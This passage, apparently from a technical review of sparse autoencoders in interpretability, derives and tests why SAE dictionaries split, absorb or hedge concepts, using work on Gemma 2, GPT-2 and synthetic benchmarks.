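The five predictions rest on experiments with images, sounds and animals, but part of an SAE's behaviour follows from its loss alone. If we know how often concepts occur together, we can work out which dictionary minimises the loss and compare it with the one a person would choose. The two dictionaries differ most when one concept is a special case of another.

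### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Wider SAEs instead had one latent for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one latent of a narrow SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a similar split between tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and those that start with a capital "L". They see little harm in it, because both latents are easy to identify and either version may be useful.

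Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind. In one SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with "S", but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. The model still represented the first letter, since it could spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) identified the letter correctly.

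The atom of latent 1085 pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, and its cosine similarity with the probe was about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing it affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the team first removed the probe's direction from the atom. In absorption, a latent for a general concept does not fire on cases that a more specific latent covers, and the specific latent carries the general concept's direction. Examining only the tokens on which latent 6510 fires would not reveal this problem.

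### Why absorption lowers the loss

Till (2024) had argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the L1 penalty can favour latents for common combinations of features over latents for the features themselves, as it favoured the aligned atom for French contracts. Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for hierarchies, where one feature (the child) is present only when another (the parent) is.

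Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the parent feature, "starts with S", and the child feature, "short". Each feature has strength 1 when present, so the input is f₁ + f₂ with probability p₁₁, f₁ alone with probability p₁₀, and zero otherwise. The degree of absorption is δ, a number between 0 and 1. The parent latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and atom f₁, and the child latent has encoder weights f₂ and atom f₂ + δf₁. The latents then have the following activities.

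| Input | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ + f₂ | p₁₁ | 1 − δ | 1 | 2 − δ |
| f₁ | p₁₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 − p₁₁ − p₁₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂. It is exact whatever the value of δ, so only the penalty can change, and its expected value is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The expected activity always falls as absorption increases. If p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.3, it falls from 0.50 with no absorption to 0.40 with full absorption, where the parent latent no longer fires on "short".

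In the proof, the child's atom grows longer as it absorbs the parent, which cannot happen in an SAE whose atoms have length one. Shortening the atom to length one multiplies the child's activity by √(1 + δ²), so the expected penalty becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. This penalty still falls until δ = 1, but only to about 0.44. The correction matters less when the child is the stronger feature. If the child's strength is 5 and the parent's is 1, separate latents need a total activity of 6, while a single aligned atom needs 5.1. Tilting the child's atom by only 11 degrees therefore saves 90% of the parent's activity, which is roughly the pattern in latent 1085.

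A penalty on L0 also favors full absorption, but the penalty falls only when δ reaches 1. Inputs with both features use two latents for every δ below 1 and one latent at δ = 1. In a TopK SAE, full absorption frees one of the k active latents to represent something else, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

The probabilities in the formula are those of the SAE's training data. If that data consists of English novels, English contracts and French contracts, French never occurs without legal language, so the loss favours a "French" latent that absorbs "legal". Adding French novels breaks this hierarchy because French then also occurs without legal language.

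Strict hierarchies are rare outside such examples, but a small amount of absorption still lowers the loss when the child occasionally occurs alone. In those cases, the child's tilted atom adds some of the parent's direction by mistake, but this squared error grows with δ², while the saving in activity grows with δ. Chanin and colleagues saw weak absorption in an artificial example where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent. They also saw partial absorption when the parent's strength varied. A single atom can only represent the two features in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent fired weakly to correct the ratio, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one case.

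The proof compares only dictionaries that differ in δ, and Chanin and colleagues state their conclusion for SAEs of this form. In this example, full absorption also can't be beaten by any other dictionary with unit-length atoms and zero offset, whatever its size: none can reconstruct the inputs exactly with a lower L1 penalty. By the triangle inequality, the activities in any exact code from such a dictionary must add up to at least the length of the input. Full absorption reaches that minimum on every input, with activity 1 for f₁ and √2 for f₁ + f₂.

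*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains absorption differently. It shows that hierarchies give rise to absorbing patterns that are partial minima of the loss, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the three remaining breeds of dog. The two accounts differ on whether better training would help. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes the loss in that theory as an approximation for sufficiently sparse features, minimised only by the true features. A better optimiser might then escape absorption. Under the L1 loss in the example above, absorption is the minimum, so better training would only bring an SAE closer to it.

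Pressure for sparsity can also favour the general concept. *HiPACE* (2026) considers child concepts, k of which are present at once, under an L0 penalty. A dictionary of children uses k latents and makes no error, while a parent atom uses one latent and leaves some error E. The parent atom gives a lower total loss once the penalty per active latent exceeds E/(k − 1). If only one child is present at a time, the parent atom doesn't reduce the number of active latents. So whether a sparse code represents "dog" or the individual breeds depends partly on how many breeds appear together.

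### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell derives conditions that hold for any data, without assuming a list of true features. The conditions apply to the SAE loss without the encoder, as in sparse coding. At a minimum of this loss, no small change in the latents' activities can lower it. Dorrell considers changes made by adding a little of the other latents' activity to one latent, or subtracting it, and readjusting the atoms to fit.

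For each latent j, let uⱼ(x) be its activity on input x divided by its average activity over all inputs. Let θ_dj be the angle between the atoms of latents d and j. For every latent d, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

(1 − cos θ_dj for every other j) ∈ convex hull of { (uⱼ(x) for every other j) : z_d(x) = 0 }

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. With only two latents, the condition requires 1 − cos θ to lie between the smallest and largest values that one latent's u takes while the other latent is off. The condition therefore connects the atoms' directions to when the latents fire.

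If a dictionary has one latent for "dog" and another for "labrador", we can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. We slightly reduce the "dog" activity wherever "labrador" is active, and tilt the "labrador" atom towards "dog" to compensate. This would fail only on an input with "labrador" on and "dog" off, where the "dog" activity would have to go below zero. No such input exists, because every labrador is a dog. Since "labrador" is always 0 while "dog" is off, the hull in the condition is the single point 0. The condition then holds only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical.

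Absorption repairs this in the earlier numerical example. With separate perpendicular atoms, 1 − cos θ is 1, but the hull contains only 0. With full absorption, the angle between the atoms is 45 degrees and 1 − cos θ is about 0.29. The child's u now ranges from 0 to 10 while the parent latent is off, and the parent's u ranges from 0 to 3.3 while the child latent is off. Both ranges contain 0.29, so the absorbing dictionary satisfies the condition.

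Splitting also satisfies the condition, by replacing "dog" with one latent per breed. No two breeds apply to the same dog, so none of these latents is nested in another. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "a dog of none of the other listed breeds". This explains how a latent can seem to detect dogs in general but miss particular breeds. In an SAE with latents for more breeds, the general latent would fire on fewer dogs.

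Two features can occur together most of the time and still meet the condition for separate latents, if each sometimes reaches its full range while the other is off. Whether these exceptions exist matters more than how common they are. Two latents that are never off at the same time can also fail the condition if their atoms point in similar directions.

For mutually exclusive categories, Dorrell gives an exact test of whether the code with one latent per category is stable. If category j applies to a fraction qⱼ of inputs, and some inputs belong to no category, the code is stable when, for every category k, the sum of qⱼ(1 − cos θ_kj) over the other categories is at most 1. Perpendicular atoms always meet this condition. Atoms that point in opposite directions are the hardest case, and they meet it if the other categories together cover at most half of the inputs. With ten equally common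 categories, the code is stable for every arrangement of the atoms once at least 44% of inputs belong to no category.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

No SAE has a latent for every concept, and whatever it leaves out ends up in the residual, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. A second condition limits what can stay there. Take a direction in which the residual varies, let s(x) be its strength in that direction, measured from its mean, and let σ² be the variance of s. For every latent d,

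−(cosine between atom d and that direction) ∈ (λ/2) × convex hull of { s(x)/σ² : z_d(x) = 0 }

If the missing concept varies widely while each latent is off, the hull is a wide interval and the concept can stay in the residual. A larger penalty λ widens the interval further, so a sparser dictionary may leave out more. The third prediction, that sparsity changes what the atoms represent, therefore has a basis in the loss.

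If the dictionary has the parent concept "dog" but not its child "labrador", however, the labrador residual takes a single value whenever "dog" is off, and the interval shrinks to a point. The "dog" atom then has to lean towards "labrador", even if the model stores the two concepts in perpendicular directions. Ignoring the penalty and the offset, the single atom with the lowest squared error leans about 17 degrees towards the child in the example with p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.3. Tests on artificial data have found the same kind of mixing, called feature hedging, in SAEs with too few latents.

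In a softer hierarchy, "yellow" might be weakly present at any time but reach full strength only in "daytime". Dorrell shows that leaving "yellow" in the residual then makes a "daytime" latent unstable only if the two features' directions point away from each other.

### Opposite atoms for one variable

Sun and colleagues (2025) found latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 that fire on 10 to 50% of inputs. Many come in pairs whose atoms point in opposite directions, and these pairs disappear in SAEs whose activities can be negative. Dorrell, who sets out to explain this work, shows that an optimal code would produce such a pair from a single variable, so the two latents need not represent opposed concepts.

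If activations vary along one line, an exact code needs an activity equal to the distance between the input and the offset c, so the penalty is lowest when c is the median. Suppose the variable equals 0 on 40% of inputs, 1 on 30% and 2 on 30%. With an offset of 0, one latent is enough and the average activity is 0.9. Moving the offset to the median, 1, lowers the average activity to 0.7 but requires two latents with opposite atoms, one for values above 1 and one for values below it.

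If the variable sits at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum and a single latent is best. Otherwise the optimum uses a pair, unless most inputs sit at the maximum. At most half of the inputs can lie on either side of a median, so neither latent fires more than half the time. This agrees with the upper limit Sun and colleagues observed. Dorrell also trained ten latents on a variable of this kind, and only two became active, with the responses the theory predicts. The threshold of one half holds for small λ and shifts somewhat for larger values.

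Changing the training data could therefore turn one latent into two. If a concept appears in 10% of one corpus and varies in strength through most of another, an optimal SAE would give it a single latent when trained on the first corpus and a pair of opposed latents when trained on the second.

### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Dorrell's conditions on pairs concern latents already in the dictionary, but adding latents creates more ways to lower the loss. Whenever two latents with different atoms fire on the same input, a single aligned atom would give a lower loss, as it did for the French contract. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary therefore activates at most one latent per input. It needs one atom for each ray of data, where a ray is a half-line starting from the offset. Inputs on the same ray differ only in their distance from the offset.

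For a small penalty, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. With a larger penalty, the offset moves somewhat, and inputs within λ/2 of it activate no latents. If every residual is shorter than λ/2, adding another latent cannot lower the loss. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

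The example of "starts with S" and "short" has two rays. Since 60% of its inputs are zero, zero is also the geometric median, and the absorbing dictionary with two latents remains optimal however many more are available. Activations from a language model, by contrast, mix many features at varying strengths, so almost every activation could lie on its own ray. A dictionary for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues collected might then need billions of atoms. O'Neill and Klindt mention an SAE trained on GPT-4 that has far fewer, with 16 million latents.

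The limit shows how an optimal dictionary changes as it grows, but we cannot tell from the loss at which width its atoms match the model's features. "Base64" may split because the model stores several closely related features that a narrow SAE could not separate. But the loss would also favour splitting if the model had only a few broad features that occur in many combinations. Finding finer latents in a wider SAE does not distinguish these explanations.

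### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the conditions on an existing SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The SAE was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. On 65,024 tokens of that text, about 3,700 latents were active more than 0.5% of the time. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the pairwise condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still with no violations. Dorrell also tested each of the 25 latents closest to failing against groups of up to 100 others, and all passed.

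The pairwise test is easy to pass. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens has a typical u of about 200 when it fires, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2. A pair therefore passes if the child fires without the parent on a single token, even at a hundredth of its usual strength. The result shows that strict hierarchies are absent among the more common latents, as the theory requires. It is weak evidence that training reached an optimum, because a dictionary of features with no hierarchy would also pass.

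The same SAE produced violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. On English web pages, one latent responds to foreign words, as in "Le Monde Diplomatique" or "résumé". On French text, it fires so widely that it is active whenever a grammatical latent for words like "as" is active, so the grammatical latent becomes its child. On the original text, such children are almost independent of their parents. In one case, 2,115 of the child's 2,129 activations on that text occurred without the parent. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of a latent that responds to islands and beaches on web pages.

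The condition on residuals gave a different ordering. French and German passed it comfortably. Code narrowly failed it for the main SAE, where four latents exceeded the limit by 1 to 5%, and clearly failed it for a version with only 768 latents. So the two conditions detect different kinds of mismatch, and French violated only the condition on how latents fire together.

Dorrell also kept the English text and applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers. This produced 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. A few latents that fired almost everywhere caused many of them. At layer 6, for example, 18 of the 22 pairs had the same parent. Layer 10 had only three violations even though its reconstruction was the worst, with a squared error greater than the variance of the activations. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how badly an SAE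 fits, but any violation is a useful warning.

These results show that the relations between latents, such as which ones exclude or contain others, depend on the text. Two latents that an optimal dictionary could keep separate for English web pages could not both remain unchanged in one optimised for French. Efficient coding predicts this, but the experiment applied an already trained SAE to new text, so researchers would have to train a new SAE on that text to see which latents would replace the old ones.

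Dorrell's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy all of them and still be far from optimal. They apply to the L1 penalty and assume that each input receives its best possible code.

### What a real encoder adds

O'Neill and Klindt proved that an ordinary SAE's one-step encoder causes the amortisation gap. For example, suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, with at most two present at once. The possible codes lie on three planes in a three-dimensional space. Before the ReLU, however, the encoder's outputs all lie on a single plane, because they are a linear function of a two-dimensional input. Setting negative values to zero cannot move every point on that plane to its correct place on the other three. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that to close the gap, the encoder must be both flexible enough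 to return the best codes and trained well enough to do so.

Dorrell's equations show that in an optimal code, each latent compares its atom with the input and subtracts the part that other active latents already explain, in proportion to the cosines between their atoms. An ordinary SAE doesn't do this subtraction. Its encoder can still be exact if the atoms are perpendicular, because there is then nothing to subtract, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular atoms. Allowing angles greater than 90 degrees raises the limit to 2n. For GPT-2 small, where n is 768, the limit is 1,536 atoms, while the SAE that Dorrell tested has 24,576.

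Absorption does not depend on an ideal encoder, since Chanin and colleagues derived it with a standard ReLU encoder. The wide limit is more doubtful. A comment on Till's post points out that a single-layer encoder could not stop latents from firing on nearby directions unless all inputs had the same length. For example, a latent with weights of length 1 and a threshold of 0.9 fires on an input of length 1 in its own direction, but also on an input of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees, where the dot product is 5. A real SAE would therefore activate many latents where the ideal code activates one.

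Different encoders also favour different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares the regions of activation space in which a latent can fire. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can be specific to a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, latents compete for k places, which makes the regions wedge-shaped and favours concepts that differ in angle. The fixed k also suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

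Hindupur and colleagues checked this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters so that no straight line separated them from the rest. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the concept it covers, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster and no more than about 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents also had difficulty with the inseparable cluster.

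In a second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents from cluster to cluster. A small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar showed signs of the same problem, since different parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions and needed different values of k.

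They also built an SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to an input's distance from a learned point and share a fixed total activity. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents can become too specialised. All the concepts in their experiments were mutually exclusive, the arrangement an optimal dictionary represents most easily, so the results do not show how these encoders would differ on hierarchies.

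The effect of the encoder complicates the fifth prediction, that the learned dictionary depends more on the data than on the algorithm. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues argue that reconstruction error and sparsity are not enough to judge how well an SAE extracts concepts. Two types of SAE could match on both measures and still find different concepts in the same activations. The prediction can still hold, but only if changing the training text alters the dictionary more than changing the encoder does.

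## Tests on artificial data where the true concepts are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so when a latent fires on an unexpected input, researchers cannot tell whether the SAE has made a mistake or the model's own feature is broader than they thought. They can tell on artificial data because they define the concepts themselves. They choose a direction for each concept, decide how often each combination of concepts occurs, and make each activation vector by adding the directions of the concepts present. After training an SAE on these vectors, they can compare its atoms with the true directions and its activities with the concepts present in each vector. But artificial data contains only the structure somebody thought to include. In the experiments below, for instance, every concept is a single direction, an assumption that suits SAEs but may not hold in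 language models.

### The cost of pure atoms

In the data of Mencattini and colleagues, concept j has a direction vⱼ of length one, and gⱼ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Each activation is the sum

x = Σⱼ gⱼ vⱼ

The polysemanticity of a dictionary with m atoms is

P = (1/m) Σᵢ [ 1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ) ]

An atom that points along one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and an atom that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally contributes 0.5. The atom (0.6, 0.8) for French contracts would contribute 0.36. P measures only purity, so a dictionary in which every atom pointed at the same concept would still get the best possible score, 0.

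Mencattini and colleagues then consider the lowest rate an SAE can reach with its distortion and polysemanticity within chosen limits. They prove that tightening the polysemanticity limit never lowers this rate or the lowest distortion at a given rate. A tighter limit only removes SAEs from the candidates, and the minimum over those that remain cannot be lower. This argument holds for any definition of the polysemanticity score P, even a random number attached to each SAE. It also allows both minimums to stay the same, as they do when no two concepts occur together and each has its own latent.

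To find the size of the cost, they assume that the concepts are perpendicular, that the SAE has no offsets, and that an atom contains each concept either fully or not at all. For an SAE with only pure atoms, the rate R and the distortion D then satisfy

R + D = average number of concepts present

because each concept the SAE codes adds one active latent and removes one unit of squared error. Suppose two concepts always occur together, on half of the inputs, so that the average number present is 1. A single joint atom codes this data with a rate of 0.5 and no error. Pure atoms need a rate of 1 to be as accurate, and at a rate of 0.5 they leave an error of 0.5.

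The same trade-off appeared in a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the concepts' directions had to overlap. Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with one to eight active latents and varied the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. Purer dictionaries had a higher rate or a larger error. In a smaller run with three latents and four concepts, the atoms started out nearly pure and rotated into mixtures as the error fell.

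### When a joint atom wins

An example with three concepts and two latents shows how the data determines whether atoms are pure or mixed. Suppose both latents can be active at once and one of them codes concept 3. The other could have a pure atom for concept 2, or a joint atom that is the sum of concepts 1 and 2 and fires only when both are present. The table gives the squared error on each kind of input, along with two invented sets of probabilities for those inputs.

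| Concepts present | Error, atoms 2 and 3 | Error, atoms 1+2 and 3 | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Write p₁₂ for the probability that concepts 1 and 2 are present without 3, and so on. The average error is p₁ + p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₁₂₃ with the pure atom and p₁ + p₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ with the joint atom. Subtracting one from the other shows that the joint atom is better when

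p₁₂ + p₁₂₃ > p₂ + p₂₃

The joint atom lowers the error only if concept 2 occurs with concept 1 more often than without it. In the high-overlap data, concept 2 occurs with concept 1 in 18% of inputs and without it in 9%, so the joint atom lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.11. In the low-overlap data, the figures are 12% and 15%, so the joint atom would raise the error from 0.20 to 0.23. Each concept has the same frequency in both datasets (20%, 27% and 40% of inputs), so only the overlap between concepts determines which dictionary is better.

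The better dictionary also depends on the sparsity limit. If only one latent may be active instead of two, an input with concepts 2 and 3 has one unit of error under either dictionary, so p₂₃ drops out and the condition becomes p₁₂ + p₁₂₃ > p₂. The low-overlap data meets this condition, since 0.12 exceeds 0.05, and the dictionary with the joint atom now has the lower error, 0.25 against 0.32. The data and the width are unchanged, so this is a small example of the third prediction, that the sparsity setting changes what the atoms represent.

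A real SAE of this kind could not implement the joint code, because a latent without an offset cannot fire only when two concepts occur together. Its input is a weighted sum, so if the sum is zero or below for each concept alone, it is also zero or below for both together. The inequalities therefore describe ideal codes, and finding out what SAEs learn requires training them.

### Too few latents

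Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular concepts, A and B. Concept A was present on 25% of inputs. When B occurred only with A, on a fifth of the inputs containing A, the latent learned mostly A but also a component of B about a quarter as large. Representing both concepts imperfectly in this way, called feature hedging, gives a lower squared error than representing one exactly and ignoring the other.

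A stronger L1 penalty did not remove the mixing in this hierarchical case. Since B never occurs without A, adding B to the encoder does not make the latent fire more often. In related experiments where the concepts were only correlated, positively or negatively, an SAE with two latents learned both concepts exactly, even with a weak penalty, so the mixing there came from having too few latents.

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, while hedging gets worse in narrower ones. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. The two can coexist in a Matryoshka SAE, where the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full width. This prevents a general latent from staying silent on special cases, but each small group behaves like a narrow SAE and hedges. Chanin and colleagues varied the weight on the small group's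 loss in an example with one parent and three equally common children. At a weight of 0.25, the two distortions nearly cancelled. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

The true directions in language models are unknown, so they looked for hedging through an expected side effect. If existing atoms contain part of a concept that has no latent, adding a latent for that concept should remove that part from them. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, made copies with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. They then measured how much the original atoms differed between the two versions along the new atoms' directions, and subtracted the difference along 64 random directions.

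For Gemma 2 2B, the result was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs, and still above zero at 65,536, the widest tested. L0 affected it much less than width did. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent whose atom lost most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

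This fits hedging, but random directions are an easy baseline to beat. New atoms tend to point in directions where activations vary a lot, and two training runs are also likely to differ most in those directions. Some of the measured change could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every concept can still mix concepts if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Concept 0 was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts exactly. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away, and the atoms for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of concept 0. With negative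 correlations, the components were negative.

We can see why from a small change to the correct dictionary. Tilt the atom for concept i slightly towards concept j, by an amount ε. On some inputs both concepts are present, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the limit leaves no place for latent j. There the squared error changes from mⱼ² to

(mⱼ − ε mᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

For small ε, the error falls by about 2ε mᵢ mⱼ, while on all other inputs it rises only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error if some inputs contain more concepts than the limit allows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum for an SAE without offsets.

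A larger experiment used 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned every concept. At an L0 of 5, every atom was a mixture, and the atoms for common concepts were affected most. At an L0 of 18, some atoms were mixtures, but many were still correct. The mixed dictionary at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, as most do, would therefore choose the mixed dictionary over the true one.

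Two SAEs with the same width, data and final L0 can learn different dictionaries if L0 changes differently during training. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the right concepts, but when L0 rose from 2 to 11, many atoms stayed wrong.

The correct L0 is unknown for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to estimate it from the atoms. If many atoms contain a little of the same concept, they should overlap more. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms was lowest at the true L0. They computed the same average for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. In both models it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 of roughly 200 on a set of over 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier may use only a few latents. Most publicly available SAEs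 have an L0 below 100, which on this evidence is too low.

This is the main test of the third prediction so far. The prediction clearly holds on artificial data, since SAEs of equal width trained on the same vectors learned different atoms at different values of L0. The evidence from language models is less direct. The average cosine depends only on the atoms, so its sharp rise at low L0, with three random seeds at each setting, means that the dictionaries differ, but it can't be used to determine which concepts each atom gained or lost.

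The figure of 200 is also less certain than the change itself. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. If so, no single L0 would suit them all. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, worked better at high L0. On the artificial data, they also came close to the correct L0 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, without tuning.

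### Correlation or joint occurrence

Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation between concepts. Mencattini and colleagues disagree, concluding that concepts mix because they occur together. Their inequalities contain the probability of joint occurrence, with no correction for how often it would happen by chance. They also conclude that independent concepts can mix and that strongly correlated ones may not.

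Much of the disagreement comes from c, the constant vector that an SAE's decoder adds to every reconstruction. Suppose a latent equals 1 exactly when concept A is present, and concept B has no latent. Without a constant vector, the amount of B in the latent's atom that minimizes squared error is P(B given A), the share of inputs with A that also have B. With a constant vector, it is P(B given A) − P(B given not A), which is zero when A and B are independent. The table applies both formulas to the four cases in *Feature Hedging*, where the SAEs did have a constant vector.

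| Relation of B to A | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Best amount of B, no constant | Best amount of B, with constant | B in the trained atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Only occurs with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Positive |
| More common with A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive, or none under a strong L1 penalty |
| Less common with A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Negative |

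The formula with a constant predicts the correct sign in all four cases, apart from the effect of the strong penalty, while the formula without one fails for the independent and the negatively related concepts. In the independent case, the trained constant vector contained B with a strength of 0.2, as the calculation requires. In the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, the mixing also had the same sign as the correlation and vanished when the correlation was zero. The proof in that paper omits the constant vector and always gives a positive tilt, so it cannot explain the negative components that appeared in training.

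The claim that independent concepts mix also depends on leaving out the constant. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 are each present on 60% of inputs, independently. Without a constant vector, the error is 0.48 for a joint atom and 0.60 for a pure atom. With the best constant vector for each, the joint atom's error is 0.30 and the pure atom's is 0.24, so the pure atom is better. Even without a constant, when the concepts are independent and equally common, the joint atom has the lower error only if each concept is present on more than half of inputs, which is far from sparse.

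The opposite claim, that correlated concepts can stay separate, depends on atoms containing each concept fully or not at all. In the low-overlap data above, concepts 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.37, yet the pure atom had a lower error than the joint one. If an atom can combine the concepts in any proportion and its activity is its dot product with the input, the best atom mixes them unequally, at (0.6, 0.8), with concept 1 as the first coordinate. Its error is 0.11, about half that of the pure atom.

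For SAEs as people train them, correlation is therefore the better guide. The two formulas give almost the same amount when concepts are rare, for example when B appears in 0.1% of text but on 20% of the inputs with A. Rarity also limits negative mixing, because the negative component cannot be larger than P(B given not A). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter". By this calculation that component would be tiny, since Harry Potter is absent from nearly all text. The concepts in their experiments were present on 5% to 40% of inputs, which is common enough for negative components to be large.

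### Sixteen thousand concepts

The experiments so far had at most 50 concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. About two thirds of the concepts belong to 128 trees in which a child occurs only with its parent and never with its siblings. Some concepts are correlated. Their frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, and rare concepts far outnumber common ones. On average, 34 concepts are present at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see the dataset as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when every concept really is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

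The test covered five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the same vectors with the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The vectors therefore contained information that a linear classifier could read but that the SAEs, trained without labels, did not fully recover. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their concept but also fire more often when it was absent.

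Better reconstruction did not mean better latents. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed them best, but their latents matched the true concepts badly. As the number of dimensions fell and the directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while its latents got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. Narrowing the amortisation gap with a stronger encoder may therefore bring the code closer to the minimum of the loss but further from the concepts. Stronger correlations between concepts also raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as hedging would.

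Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from results like these that the SAE's design and training are the bottleneck, since the data already meets the SAE's assumptions. Mencattini and colleagues hold that only different training data can reduce polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion. The Matryoshka result is compatible with both positions, because changing the design gave better latents but worse reconstruction. When there are four times as many concepts as latents, any SAE that minimises squared error can lower it by mixing concepts within a latent, so part of the shortfall comes from the choice of width.

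### Counting bits instead of latents

Width and L0 both affect which concepts mix, but researchers cannot use the loss to choose either. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing them by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations through the SAE. Unlike L0, description length includes the bits needed to identify each active latent.

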